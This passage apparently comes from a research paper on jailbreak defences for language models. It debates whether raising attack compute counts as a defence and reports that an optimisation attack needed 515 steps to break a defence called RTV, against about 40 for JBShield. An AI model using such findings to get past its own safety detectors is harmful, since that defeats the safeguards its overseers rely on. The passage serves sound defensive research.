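Researchers disagree about whether increasing the computation an attack needs counts as a defence. Jain and colleagues argue that it does, since attacks on text already take so much computation that the attacker's computing budget is a real limit. *The Attacker Moves Second* gives no credit for a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in a day. By that standard, the extra computation needed to attack RTV means little. The search took 515 steps against RTV, 13 times the roughly 40 it took against JBShield, but 515 steps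 is roughly the length of one standard GCG run.
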